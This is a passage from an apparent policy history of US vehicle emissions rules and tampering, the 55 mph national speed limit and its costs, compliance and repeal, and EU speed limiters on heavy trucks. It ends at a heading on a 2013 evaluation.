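Ann Johnson argues that nobody expected emissions rules to turn the car into a computer on wheels. Engineers first added one device after another, then grew dissatisfied with the clutter and began to manage the whole combustion process electronically. She credits these computers with making cars more reliable. Engineers achieved this benefit by solving an incidental loss, without having to persuade the regulator to relax the rules.

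### Did buyers hold on to their old cars?

Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970, argued that an individual buyer would not voluntarily pay extra for emissions control, even if society needed it. He therefore favored regulation that applied to everyone. Buyers who disliked the new engines could still buy a used car or keep their old one longer.

Carmakers tried to keep price increases below inflation because they expected higher prices to make customers put off buying or choose a cheaper model. Sales fell by almost a quarter between 1973 and 1975, and in 1980 and 1981 they were about a third below their 1978 peak. Both falls coincided with recessions, and the second also coincided with high car-loan rates, which peaked at almost 18 percent in 1982. Chen and colleagues conclude that emissions limits reduced total sales only slightly. They infer this mainly from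 the fact that emissions equipment made up only a small part of car prices, so their conclusion doesn't cover buyers who stayed away because the new cars ran badly.

Buyers can shift a car purchase by a year or two. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $1,300 rebate on new cars in 1980 would have brought forward 1.7 million purchases and added 0.8 million, while another 5.8 million buyers would have received it for cars they were going to buy anyway. But a rebate ends, which gives buyers a reason to hurry. Someone who disliked the cars of 1973 had little to gain by waiting for 1974, unless they expected a better engine soon.

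Used-car prices rose relative to new-car prices in the early 1970s. This is the clearest sign that buyers preferred older cars, but price controls on new cars may explain it instead. Any wave of delayed purchases was too small to stand out from the swings in the economy, as one would expect when a rule applies to all new cars and the loss amounts to a few percent of the price.

### Tampering and the wrong fuel

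Some owners kept the new car but modified it. EPA inspectors checked vehicles for removed or disabled emissions equipment, and the agency's surveys give the best measure of how often this happened. *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (EPA, 1980) covered 2,499 vehicles. *Protecting Our Air* (EPA Journal, 1984) reported a later survey without its sample size, and *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported one of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities.

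| Survey | Vehicles | Tampered | Arguably tampered | Leaded fuel in a car built for unleaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1979 | 2,499 | 18.0% | 46.5% | not reported |
| EPA Journal, 1984 | not reported | almost 26% | not reported | about 14% |
| Los Angeles Times, 1985 | 4,426 | 22% | 29% | 14% |

"Arguably tampered" means that inspectors found something wrong but could not tell whether it was deliberate. That category was so large in 1979 that the true tampering rate could have been anywhere from about one vehicle in five to nearly two in three. The surveys also covered different places, so the change from 18 to 26 to 22 percent is not good evidence of a trend.

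Misfuelling, or putting leaded petrol in a car built for unleaded, ruins the catalyst. Estimates of how often it happened depend heavily on how researchers measured it. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) found a rate of only about 1.6 percent among cars with catalysts, well below what the EPA had predicted. The study covered refuelling in one state during a petrol shortage, when few catalyst cars were more than four years old. A later study, *Vehicle misfueling in California*, found that misfuelling became more common as vehicles aged. *Patterns of vehicle misfueling in 1981 and 1982*, which used petrol diaries from 5,000 families across the country, described misfuelling as widespread and attributed it to the growing number and age of cars with catalysts. The EPA thought its own 1982 figure of 13.5 percent was probably too low, because only volunteers had their cars tested.

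Price was a strong motive for misfuelling. Leaded regular cost about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded in 1984, a saving of $1.40 on a 20-gallon tank. Drivers in the later California study also mentioned performance, including "pinging", the rattle of an engine knocking on low-octane fuel, and some said they could not find unleaded. Leaded petrol had the higher octane rating, so the complaint about pinging was reasonable. Misfuelling was more than twice as common at self-service pumps, where no attendant was watching. Unleaded pumps had narrower nozzles to fit the narrower filler necks of cars that required unleaded, and drivers got round this by enlarging or breaking the restrictor in the neck.

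Power seems to have mattered more to the people who altered the engine itself. *Tampering with auto emissions* mentions changes to the exhaust recirculation, the mixture screws and the device that delayed the spark, and describes owners as mistaken in hoping for better performance. This is probably too sweeping, because an owner could well have regained some power by advancing the timing on a 1973 car that had lost it to a late spark. On a 1980 car the catalyst reduced power only slightly, so removing it gained an owner little apart from cheaper fuel.

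EPA Journal argued against misfuelling on financial grounds, citing the carmakers' trade association's estimate that drivers who saved seven cents on fuel would spend 26 cents on repairs to fouled plugs, exhausts and sensors. But drivers saved money at every fill-up, while the repairs came later and perhaps fell to the next owner, so some misfuelling was rational for the driver even if the estimate was right.

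In EPA tests, one tankful of leaded petrol tripled a car's hydrocarbon emissions, on average, and doubled its carbon monoxide. Removing or disabling the converter could raise emissions by up to 800 percent. If 14 percent of cars were misfuelled and emitted three times the hydrocarbons they should, total hydrocarbon emissions from all cars would be 28 percent higher.

Enforcement could not do much about this. *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditing office, concluded that active federal enforcement would need a large staff and would probably be impractical. In the year to September 1984 the EPA issued just over 500 citations for tampering, mostly against businesses, since federal law did not yet make individual drivers liable. Inspectors caught a muffler shop in Corpus Christi, Texas, that had been removing converters. Of the 24 vehicles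 it altered, 22 belonged to the fleets of 14 businesses. In Copley, Ohio, the police department had fitted an unleaded nozzle to a leaded pump to fuel its own cars. States could reach more drivers by requiring annual inspections, but only 14 of the 65 areas where the EPA wanted these inspections had them.

The EPA's more promising idea was to remove the price advantage that led drivers to misfuel, which inspectors could not do. In July 1984 it proposed to cut the lead in leaded petrol by 91 percent from January 1986. Leaded petrol would then cost refiners more to make than unleaded, and the agency hoped pump prices would follow. The proposal's main purpose was to protect children from lead, and the EPA expected $1.8 billion of benefits in 1986 at a cost of $575 million. Leaded petrol disappeared from American roads in 1996.

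### When average power returned

The power losses caused by emissions limits had mostly disappeared by the early 1980s. Between 1979 and 1981, when the limits tightened most sharply, engines shrank in every class of car but horsepower stayed fairly stable, so engines produced more power per cubic inch. Average horsepower stayed low for some years afterward because the average engine was small.

In the EPA's yearly trends data, which begin with 1975 models, average horsepower regained its 1975 level around the start of the 1990s. But power had already fallen by 1975, so estimating when it returned to its earlier level requires combining two other sources. In the sample that Berry and colleagues used, the average car had about 148 horsepower in 1972 and close to 100 in 1982. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) reports that the average horsepower of new cars rose 80 percent between 1980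 and 2004. Assuming steady growth, the average would have returned to 148 in the second half of the 1990s. That date could be wrong by several years because the samples differ and growth was not steady.

Acceleration recovered earlier than engine power because the cars of the 1980s were much lighter. In 1982, horsepower per pound was only about 8 percent below its 1972 level, and at the rate implied by Knittel's figures for power and weight, it would have returned to that level before 1990.

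Emissions standards caused little of this delay, because engineers could have built more powerful clean cars from the early 1980s, and they did build some.

### Forgone gains

From 1980 on, the question changes from what a rule took away to what it kept buyers from gaining. Knittel studied how carmakers used two and a half decades of engineering progress. Engineers can turn a better engine into more miles per gallon, or use it to move a heavier car, or make it more powerful at the same fuel use. Using data on nearly every model sold from 1980 to 2006, he estimated

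$$\ln \text{mpg}_{it} = T_t + \beta_1 \ln w_{it} + \beta_2 \ln hp_{it} + \beta_3 \ln tq_{it} + X_{it}'B + \epsilon_{it}$$

for each car $i$ in year $t$, where $w$ is weight, $hp$ is horsepower, $tq$ is torque (the engine's turning force), and $X$ covers other features such as a manual gearbox. The term $\epsilon$ is whatever the equation leaves out. The interesting term is $T_t$, which has one value for each year. If a car of the same weight, power and torque goes further on a gallon in 1990 than in 1980, $T_t$ has risen, and the increase measures progress.

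For cars, a 10 percent cut in weight was associated with over 4 percent better fuel economy, and a 10 percent cut in horsepower with a 2.7 percent improvement. At that rate, the 80 percent rise in horsepower between 1980 and 2004 left the average car's fuel economy about 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

Knittel concluded that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent from 1980 to 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose by 15 percent. Part of the gap reflects the growth of light trucks from about 20 percent of sales in 1980 to 51 percent in 2004. Petrol prices fell by 30 percent in real terms over the same years, and fuel-economy standards hardly changed after the mid-1980s, so neither gave buyers or carmakers much reason to choose efficiency over size and power.

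Makers may have spent more on each engine over time, in which case $T_t$ mixes progress with higher spending. Knittel tested several proxies for that spending and judged the error small. He does not claim that buyers would have been better off with the more efficient cars, and many of them clearly wanted the power.

A tighter fuel-economy standard shifts some of this progress from speed back to efficiency, so cars still get faster, but more slowly. Suppose a family car takes 9.0 seconds to reach 60 mph, and engineers could cut that by 0.2 seconds a year. If a tighter standard led them to put half of each year's progress into fuel economy, they would cut it by only 0.1 seconds a year.

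| Year | Seconds to 60 mph, old standard | Seconds to 60 mph, tighter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Under the tighter standard, each year's car is still quicker than the last, so a buyer who compares the new car with the old one notices no loss. But by year five the car is half a second slower than it would have been without it. If buyers would pay $600 to make the car a second quicker, the standard costs each of them $300 in performance, and they are better off only if the extra fuel economy saves them more than that. The $300 depends on the assumed $600, and the range of values that Greene and colleagues cite would make the half-second worth anywhere from about $40 to about $1,400.

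In *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?*, Leard, Linn and Zhou tried to measure this for American standards after 2012, using survey data on new-car buyers. They found that makers had given up performance improvements to meet the tightening standards. Buyers undervalued fuel savings, which is a reason to think a standard could help them by giving them savings they would not have chosen, but they also valued performance highly. The performance they missed was worth about as much to them as the fuel they saved, so the net benefit to them was roughly zero.

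This result covers only buyers, so it leaves out the benefit to everyone else of burning less fuel, which is a large part of the case for the standards. It also depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. The paper points out that when standards stood still, makers raised performance and left fuel economy alone, which supports its comparison. Knittel, however, found that progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when standards were rising quickly and petrol was expensive. If tighter standards speed up engineering as well as redirect it, buyers give up less than estimates based on a fixed rate of progress suggest.

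In Europe, the lasting loss was in residual quality, which a study of power alone would have missed. Lin and Linn cite earlier work that found slight reductions in horsepower and weight when the carbon dioxide rules first tightened, but in their own data, which run to 2017, those reductions had not lasted.

American carmakers now have much less reason to give up performance. In 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero, NHTSA proposed to loosen the standards, and the EPA moved to repeal its greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles.

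## The 55 mph national speed limit in the United States, 1974 to 1995

In 1974, while carmakers were still reducing engine power to meet emissions limits, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 mph to save oil. It kept the limit because road deaths fell sharply that year. The limit made trips longer without changing the cars themselves. Large majorities told pollsters that they supported it, yet by the early 1980s most traffic on the fastest roads was exceeding it. Congress let states raise the limit on rural Interstate highways in 1987 and repealed it in 1995.

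### From saving oil to saving lives

Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in late 1973, and some states began lowering their speed limits that November. The President proposed a national limit of 50 mph. The trucking industry objected, so the administration suggested 55 for trucks and 50 for cars, and Congress chose 55 for everyone. All the states had adopted it by March 1974. The federal government had set a speed limit only once before, in 1942, when it ordered 35 mph to save rubber and petrol during the war.

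The best account of the limit's effects is *55* (1984), by the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Research Council. Congress requested the report, and the committee of 19 specialists that wrote it included people from universities, the police, the trucking industry and Ford.

States had usually set a limit by measuring traffic and choosing the speed that 85 percent of drivers did not exceed, which by design left about one driver in seven speeding. The national limit departed from that practice. The average vehicle on a rural Interstate was travelling at 65 mph in 1973, so the typical driver had to slow down or break the new law.

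The average speed on rural Interstates fell to 57.6 mph in 1974, and the share of vehicles going faster than 65 mph fell from 50 percent to 9 percent. The average then rose a little each year, reaching 59.1 mph in 1983. By then, speeds on urban Interstates had almost returned to their old level.

The limit saved little oil. The committee estimated the saving at 167,000 barrels a day in 1983, which was 1.8 percent of the petroleum used by American transport and about a tenth of the shortage during the embargo. Congress made the limit permanent in 1975 mainly because traffic deaths had fallen.

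Congress could not police the roads itself, so it used federal highway money to pressure the states. At first, governors had to certify each year that their states were enforcing the limit. Congress judged this too weak, and in 1978 it set compliance targets. From 1979 a state could lose some federal highway aid if more than 70 percent of its traffic on 55 mph roads exceeded the limit, and the permitted share was to fall to 30 percent by 1983. Few states could have met that schedule. In 1981 Congress settled on a permitted share of 50 percent, with a maximum penalty of about 3 or 4 percent of a state's total highway aid.

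Nothing in the car enforced the limit. A driver could recover all the lost speed by pressing the accelerator, without tampering with any equipment. A speed limiter like those fitted to European trucks would have prevented this. Compliance depended on what drivers thought of the law and whether they expected the police to stop them.

### How many lives the limit saved

Road deaths fell from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974, a drop of about 9,100 that was unprecedented in peacetime. The limit took effect at about the same time as the embargo, petrol queues and a weak economy, and roads and cars were already becoming safer. The committee therefore had to estimate how many people would have died in 1974 without the limit.

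Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles had fallen by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1946. At that pace, the rate would have fallen from 4.24 in 1973 to about 4.11 in 1974, which accounts for about 1,700 of the 9,100 fewer deaths. Americans also drove 1.45 percent less, which accounts for another 800. Together, the trend and the reduced driving explain about 28 percent of the drop.

Deaths fell by about 6,300 on the Interstates and the main and secondary rural highways, where speed limits had mostly changed. Subtracting the same 28 percent leaves a drop of about 4,500 that lower speeds might explain, along with anything else unusual about 1974.

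The committee also looked for other changes that could have reduced deaths without the limit, such as the embargo mainly stopping risky trips like late-night weekend drives. Deaths between 10 pm and 1 am on Fridays instead rose from 17.1 to 21.2 percent of the total, and the share of victims aged 15 to 24 also rose. Visits to national parks fell by only 1.6 percent, about as much as driving in general. The death rate also stayed well below its 1973 level in 1975 and 1976, after traffic had recovered.

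Death rates also fell most where speeds fell most. They dropped by 32 percent on Interstates, 17 percent on other main highways and 13 percent on secondary roads, and did not change on local streets. Two other declines do not fit this pattern well. Pedestrian deaths fell by 17 percent, which the committee could not fully explain. The death rate also fell sharply on federally aided urban roads, where the old limits were probably already below 55 mph, although officials had doubled the mileage in that category between the two years.

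Other methods gave a range of answers:

| Method | Deaths avoided in 1974 |
|---|---|
| Federal statistical model of monthly deaths | 7,532 |
| Department of Transportation's early estimate (66 percent of the drop) | about 6,000 |
| Studies of single states, scaled up to the country | 2,300 to 5,500 |
| Experience of other countries that lowered limits | 2,900 to 5,000 |
| The committee's own judgement | 3,000 to 5,000 |

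The first row comes from *The Effectiveness of the 55 MPH National Maximum Speed Limit* (1980), a government study that estimated the limit saved 41,951 lives from 1974 to 1979. According to the committee, an earlier version of its model gave an estimate of 10,400 lives saved a year, more than the total drop in deaths. Adding a term for the improving trend lowered the estimate to about 7,500. Because one change to the model made such a large difference, the result is a weak basis for any exact number.

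The second row comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *55 mph fact book*. The committee thought a two-thirds share was too high because that estimate attributed to the limit everything that the trend and reduced driving did not explain. Government agencies responsible for defending the limit produced the two largest estimates in the table, which is another reason to prefer the lower range.

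State studies had better records, but their results varied widely. The share of the drop they attributed to lower speeds was 21 to 24 percent in Maryland, 39 and 46 percent in two studies of California, and 60 percent in Illinois. Some of the variation is real, since Maryland had few roads with high limits to begin with, and some reflects the methods. The Illinois study used a variable that was off before the limit and on after it, so it would also have picked up other lasting changes that began in 1974.

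By 1983 conditions had changed, and the committee adjusted its estimate in three ways. It cut the effect by 20 percent because drivers had sped up, and by another 23 percent because better cars, roads and medical care had made all driving safer. It then raised the result by 24 percent because people were driving more. Multiplying the three factors gives

$$0.80 \times 0.77 \times 1.24 \approx 0.76$$

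so the original 3,000 to 5,000 lives become about 2,300 to 3,800. The committee rounded this to 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year.

### The price in hours

Motorists spent about 1.04 billion more hours on the road in 1982 than they would have at 1973 speeds. That is about 350,000 hours per life saved if the limit saved 3,000 lives, the middle of the committee's range. It is 520,000 hours at 2,000 lives and 260,000 at 4,000. The limit also prevented roughly one serious injury for each life saved.

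The 350,000 hours of extra driving for each life saved equal about 40 years of continuous driving. The average person killed on the road in 1982 would otherwise have lived about another 41 years. The committee concluded that the limit added about one year of driving for each year of life it saved, and thought most people would accept that trade.

The comparison is too favorable to the limit, because the extra hours were all waking hours and a year of life includes sleep. At 16 waking hours a day, 350,000 hours is 60 years of waking time, against 41 years gained. But time spent driving is not lost as completely as time lost to death, and many people enjoy some of it.

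The limit added about 7 hours a year to a driver's travel time and prevented about one death a year for every 50,000 drivers. Drivers could notice the extra time on a long trip, but not such a small change in risk.

Even the lost time was easy to miss on short trips. A ten-mile commute took less than a minute longer at 1983 speeds than at 1973 speeds, even if the whole trip was on a rural Interstate. Earlier research suggested that most commuters ignored delays of two to four minutes. Delays that people ignore may be worth less per hour than the half-hour a salesman loses on a day's drive across Nebraska, so any single dollar value for the billion hours is doubtful.

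The cost per life also depended heavily on the road. Rural Interstates have wide medians, no crossroads and gentle curves, so slowing down on them saved relatively few lives. They were also the roads where speeds had fallen most. The committee divided the effects as follows:

| Type of road | Lives saved a year | Extra driving (years) | Years of driving per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Interstates | 525 | 50,800 | 97 |
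| Urban Interstates and freeways | 375 | 11,600 | 31 |
| Rural arterials (main roads, mostly two-lane) | 1,650 | 46,800 | 28 |
| Rural collectors (roads feeding the main ones) | 650 | 9,200 | 14 |

Rural Interstates accounted for 43 percent of the extra driving time and 16 percent of the lives saved. Each life saved there took 97 years of extra driving, or about 850,000 hours, compared with an average of 25 years on the other roads. The burden was heavier in many western states, where rural Interstates carried more than 15 percent of all traffic, versus about 6 percent in some north-eastern states.

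*The High Cost of the 55 MPH Speed Limit*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, valued the billion hours at $3.65 each, which it gave as the minimum wage. It compared the $3.65 billion total with fuel savings of just under $350 million, with oil at about $13 a barrel. The fuel figure is low, since 167,000 barrels a day at $13 comes to about $790 million a year. The hourly value is more defensible. Studies that the committee reviewed valued commuting time at one-third to two-thirds of a person's wage, although a truck driver's working hour is worth more than that.

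A rough calculation from the committee's figures shows how much the net cost per life saved depends on the road and the price of oil. It subtracts the value of the fuel saved from the cost of the extra travel time, then divides by the lives saved. The committee's valuation of the fuel implies an oil price of about $33 a barrel.

| Assumptions | Cost per life saved, rural Interstates | Cost per life saved, other 55 mph roads |
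|---|---|---|
| $3.65 an hour, oil at $33 | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| $3.65 an hour, oil at $13 | $2.8 million | $0.6 million |
| $7.30 an hour, oil at $13 | $5.9 million | $1.4 million |

These figures overstate the cost because they leave out avoided injuries and medical bills. They also leave out the cost of policing, which the committee put at $118 million a year and which speeding fines roughly covered. On the ordinary roads, fuel savings offset most of the cost of lost time when oil was expensive, but much less of it when oil was cheap. On rural Interstates, the limit was expensive whatever the price of oil.

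*Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit* (1988) completed the committee's figures for this kind of calculation and separated the effects on rural Interstates from those on all other roads. Over a range of plausible values for time, it found that saving a life through the 55 mph limit cost much more on rural Interstates than elsewhere, and more than saving one through other highway safety measures. It concluded that the case for higher limits on rural Interstates was strong.

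### Why people supported the limit and broke it

In a 1982 Gallup poll, 76 percent of Americans favoured keeping the limit and 21 percent opposed it. Support was strongest in the East, at 81 percent, compared with 72 percent in the West and 70 percent in the South. In a 1979 survey, 68 percent of drivers said the maximum should be the same throughout the country.

In 1983, more than half the traffic on 55 mph roads exceeded the limit in 37 states, up from 30 in 1982 and 21 in 1981. On rural Interstates, nearly three-quarters of drivers were speeding.

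According to the committee, most people thought that driving at up to 60 mph respected the spirit of the law. In a 1978 survey, only 18.5 percent of drivers said the police should start writing tickets at 55 mph, while nearly half chose 60. A driver who did 59 mph and supported the 55 mph limit was therefore consistent, even though he counted as an offender under the federal measure. In 1979, 72 percent of drivers on rural Interstates exceeded 55 mph, but 68 percent drove no faster than 60.

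The other explanation was that the people who drove most liked the limit least, and they passed roadside sensors more often than other people but counted only once in polls. Support was 89 percent among people who drove less than 2,000 miles a year and 54 percent among those who drove more than 30,000.

This second explanation is true but probably minor. Weighting respondents to that 1980 survey by miles driven, and assuming that the heaviest drivers averaged 40,000 miles, lowers support only from about 79 percent to about 72 percent. Heavy drivers would count for more on Interstates, but opponents were still too few to account for most of the speeding, so many supporters must have been speeding too.

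A third possibility is that people wanted other drivers to slow down. A driver saves time and adds only a little to his own risk by speeding, but he is safer if everyone else drives slowly. He can reasonably support the limit and still break it. Pollsters did not ask about this directly, but in 1980, 44 percent of drivers thought enforcement was not strict enough, and only 4 percent thought it too strict.

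### Low fines, few patrols and adjusted figures

Some state legislatures weakened the limit without repealing it. Nevada charged drivers a $5 "energy-wasting" fee, or $15 with court costs, for exceeding 55 mph but staying within its old limit. Arizona fined drivers $15 for speeds between 55 and 65 mph. Oklahoma and South Dakota hid such offences from public view so that insurance companies could not use them to raise premiums. Higher premiums were probably the most expensive consequence of a speeding conviction.

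Congress suspected that these low penalties encouraged speeding, but the committee found no identifiable relationship between state penalties and compliance. In 1983, 58.5 percent of traffic exceeded the limit in the seven states with the lowest penalties, compared with 51.9 percent in the states with the highest. But on rural Interstates the share was 73 percent in both groups, and the low-penalty states wrote about twice as many tickets per mile driven. The committee thought that local opinion might explain both weak laws and fast driving.

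The chance of meeting a patrol car affected drivers' speed more than the fine did. There was one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road with a 55 mph limit. In 1982 California spent an extra $1.3 million on overtime patrols on a few busy Interstates, and the share of drivers speeding there on weekdays fell only from 78.2 to 74.7 percent. On weekends, when the extra patrols stopped, speeding rose. Other trials also slowed traffic, but the effect usually disappeared within a day or two of the patrols leaving.

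Drivers also had ways to find out where the police were. Radar detectors in their cars sounded an alarm when they picked up a police radar beam, and truckers and other drivers warned each other over citizens' band (CB) radio, a short-range two-way radio. A change in how states measured speeds gives a rough idea of how well this worked. Around 1981, many states switched from radar to wire loops buried in the road, which drivers could not detect. Average recorded speeds rose by 6.4 percent in states that switched that year and by 0.8 percent in states that already had loops. Some of the difference arose because loops also recorded at night, when traffic was faster, but some of it was probably because drivers had been slowing down for the radar.

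The states had a cheaper way to protect their federal money, which was to adjust their figures. Federal rules let them allow for drivers whose speedometers read too low and who were speeding without knowing it. In a method that California devised and most states adopted, the state counted only half of the drivers doing between 55 and 60 mph:

$$D = 0.5\,(A - B) + B$$

Here $A$ is the percentage of traffic faster than 55 mph, $B$ the percentage faster than 60, and $D$ the percentage that the state reported. In 1980 California had $A = 61.7$ and $B = 27.4$, which gave $D = 44.5$, below the limit of 50. The committee objected that some speedometers read too high, so drivers who wrongly think they are speeding should offset those who speed without knowing it. In 1983 all 37 states where most traffic exceeded 55 mph brought their figures within the 50 percent limit. Oklahoma's went from 60.4 to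 49.8 percent. Nevada had brought its figure down from 51.2 to exactly 50.0 percent by reclassifying some rural highways as urban.

The target also drew police to the safest roads. Interstates carried much of the traffic that the federal measure counted, so a state could improve its score fastest by patrolling them. Oregon's state police devoted a third of their patrol time for the 55 mph limit to freeways, which had 6 percent of fatal accidents. An officer in another state said that half of all collisions there were on secondary roads, but that the limit forced police to spend 75 percent of their patrol hours on main roads.

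### Truck firms and truck drivers

Large trucking firms and their trade association publicly supported the limit, while drivers who owned their trucks opposed it. They disagreed mostly because of who paid for fuel and who bore the extra driving time.

The delivery company UPS found in a 1977 test that a truck burned 32 percent less fuel at 55 mph than at 65. An engineer for a group of freight companies estimated that the lower speed reduced tyre wear by 16 percent and made engines last 12 to 20 percent longer. Some carriers also reported lower insurance rates. In the limit's first months, a column in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet told fleet managers that they were saving money and gaining safety while giving up only their time.

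Owner-drivers also saved fuel by driving more slowly, but they covered fewer miles a day because safety rules limited their working hours. The Independent Drivers Association calculated that a 435-mile trip, including stops, took 7 hours 43 minutes at 65 mph and 8 hours 48 minutes at 55 mph. A driver who earned about $1 a mile could earn another $65 in the time saved at the higher speed, and the association estimated that some drivers lost $15,000 a year. That estimate leaves out fuel savings and assumes that drivers obeyed the speed limit, but in surveys at truck stops, owner-drivers said they averaged 63 mph on the open road.

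Many states already had lower limits for trucks, and average truck speeds fell by only about 2 mph, compared with 7 mph for cars. In 1975 Congress also let states raise truck weight limits on Interstates as partial compensation, and about a dozen did. One study the committee cited estimated that the speed limit raised the cost of running trucks on Interstates by 2 to 3 percent in 1975, counting only time and fuel. Bus companies lost more labour time. Greyhound, which ran most scheduled long-distance buses, estimated that its drivers' productivity fell by 10 percent.

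Applying the limit to every carrier probably also helped the large firms, because a firm that slowed its trucks did not lose customers to faster rivals unless those rivals broke the limit.

### Average speed or differences in speed

In 1974 drivers slowed down, and their speeds became more uniform because the fastest drivers slowed the most. This makes it hard to tell whether lower average speed or smaller differences in speed saved lives. If it was lower average speed, any higher limit would kill people. But if it was smaller differences, a 65 mph limit that most drivers obeyed might be nearly as safe as a 55 mph limit that some obeyed and others ignored.

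The case for average speed rests on physics. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the driver's reaction time and $a$ is how hard the car brakes. Under normal braking, a car travelling at 55 mph needs 217 feet after the driver hits the brakes, and one travelling at 70 mph needs 351 feet. The committee gave the example of a truck lying across the road 290 feet ahead. A driver doing 55 mph stops in time, one doing 60 mph hits the truck at 22 mph, and one doing 65 mph hits it at 35 mph. The faster crash is also more likely to kill. In a study of about 10,000 crashes from 1977 to 1979, a driver whose speed changed by 50 mph in the collision was twice as likely to die as one whose speed changed by 40 mph.

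Vehicles meet more often when their speeds differ. When some cars do 50 mph and others 75 mph, there is more overtaking and lane changing, and a greater chance of rear-end collisions. Research from the 1960s on about 6,800 crashes on two-lane rural roads found that drivers going 25 mph faster or slower than the rest of the traffic were about ten times as likely to crash. The result for slow drivers may partly reflect cars that were slowing to turn or leave the road, rather than cruising slowly.

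The committee compared death rates across 48 states using a statistical model with five factors, including variation in speed, traffic density and the number of teenagers. Of the five, variation in speed had the strongest link with deaths. But the model left out average speed, so it could not show that variation mattered more. It also left out road quality, which differs between states and could affect both speeds and deaths.

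In separate comparisons, a state's death rate was weakly linked to the share of traffic faster than 65 mph and not linked to the share faster than 55 mph. The share faster than 55 mph determined whether a state could lose highway money.

The committee cut its 1974 estimate by 20 percent to allow for faster driving, and this figure reflects the same uncertainty. By 1983 drivers had regained about 40 percent of the speed they had given up, but the variation in speeds seemed to have stayed low. The limit had therefore lost 40 percent of its effect if average speed mattered and none if variation did, and the committee's figure is halfway between the two.

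The committee did not think variation alone could explain the gains, but it suggested how the federal government could take variation into account. A state would get one point for each percent of its drivers doing 55 to 59 mph, five points for each percent doing 60 to 64, and ten for each percent doing 65 or more, and it would fail if it scored more than, say, 300. A state where everyone drove at 57 mph would score 100 and pass, while a state where two-thirds drove below 55 and one-third drove at 65 would score about 333 and fail. Under the existing rule the first state would fail and the second would pass, although the second would probably be more dangerous.

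### The limit's relaxation and repeal

The committee recommended keeping the limit on urban highways and ordinary rural roads but could not agree about rural Interstates. It estimated that going back to the old speeds on those roads would save 445 million hours a year, burn about 10 million more barrels of oil and kill about 500 more people. Some members wanted no exceptions. Others would have let a state raise the limit only if it took another safety measure, such as passing a seat belt law, but they could not find a practical way to guarantee that deaths would not rise.

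Some members also worried that higher limits on the Interstates would lead people to drive faster on other roads. In North Carolina, drivers had slowed slightly in 1974 even on roads where the limit had not changed, and the differences between their speeds had shrunk by more than half. People who became used to 65 mph on the Interstate might likewise speed up on two-lane roads, where the risk was much greater, and the forecast of 500 deaths would then be too low.

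In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on rural Interstates, without requiring any other safety measure. These were the roads where the limit added the most travel time for each life it saved, and where the most drivers ignored it. Oil had also become much cheaper by then, which weakened the original reason for the law. The national limit otherwise lasted until 1995, when Congress repealed it and returned the decision to the states, which had set their own peacetime speed limits from 1901 to 1974.

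## Speed limiters on heavy trucks in the European Union

Heavy trucks in the European Union must have a speed limiter that cuts in at 90 km/h (56 mph), so their drivers can't ignore it the way American drivers could ignore the 55 mph limit. The EU required limiters on its heaviest trucks in 1992 and extended the rule to lighter ones in 2002. Trucking companies have put up little resistance, but nobody has clearly measured how many lives the rule saves.

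### Why trucks have speed to spare

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the safety reason for the original law. A truck needs much more power to climb a hill than to cruise on the flat, so an engine strong enough for slopes can drive the truck on level roads at speeds that its brakes and tyres are not designed for.

The power that a truck needs at its wheels is

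$$P = v\,(mgs + mgc + kv^2)$$

where $v$ is its speed, $m$ its mass, $g$ the strength of gravity and $s$ the slope of the road. The constant $c$ measures the drag of the tyres and $k$ the resistance of the air. The table uses plausible round values for a 40-tonne truck, with $c = 0.006$ and $k = 3.6$ in metric units.

| Situation | Speed | Power at the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Level road | 90 km/h | 115 kW |
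| Climbing a 4 percent slope | 50 km/h | 260 kW |
| Level road | 130 km/h | 255 kW |

A truck that can climb this slope at 50 km/h therefore has enough power to reach about 130 km/h on a flat road, if its gears allow it. At that speed it carries twice as much energy as at 90 km/h, so it needs twice the distance to stop under the same braking.

Regulators could have capped engine power instead, but that would have hurt hauliers far more. A truck with only the 115 kW it needs for 90 km/h on the flat would climb the same slope at about 23 km/h and delay the traffic behind it. A limiter caps the truck's speed but leaves its full engine power available for hills.

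On a modern truck the limiter is mostly software. The engine's computer reads the road speed and cuts the fuel as the truck approaches the set maximum. Unlike the derates that follow a fault in an emissions system, this happens even when nothing is wrong with the truck. A basic limiter does not apply the brakes, so a loaded truck can still exceed 90 km/h downhill. It also does not adjust to the posted speed limit, so it does not slow a truck doing 70 km/h through a village.

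### What the law requires

Directive 92/6/EEC, which the EU adopted in February 1992, required speed limiters on the heaviest goods vehicles and on large buses. Directive 2002/85/EC extended the requirement to the lighter classes. EU law classifies goods vehicles by maximum mass, including the load.

| Class of goods vehicle | Maximum mass | Law that requires a limiter |
|---|---|---|
| N1, mostly vans | up to 3.5 tonnes | none |
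| N2, lighter trucks | over 3.5 and up to 12 tonnes | Directive 2002/85/EC |
| N3, heavy trucks | over 12 tonnes | Directive 92/6/EEC |

Goods vehicles in the two upper classes may use the road only with a limiter set so that they cannot exceed 90 km/h.

The law intentionally reduces how far a truck can travel in a day. In eight hours of steady motorway driving, a truck covers 720 km at 90 km/h and 800 km at 100 km/h. Hauliers did not lose all of that distance, however, because many countries already set lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. Germany, for example, limits heavy trucks to 80 km/h on motorways. In such countries, the limiter only prevented speeds that were already illegal.

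### What the 2013 evaluation found

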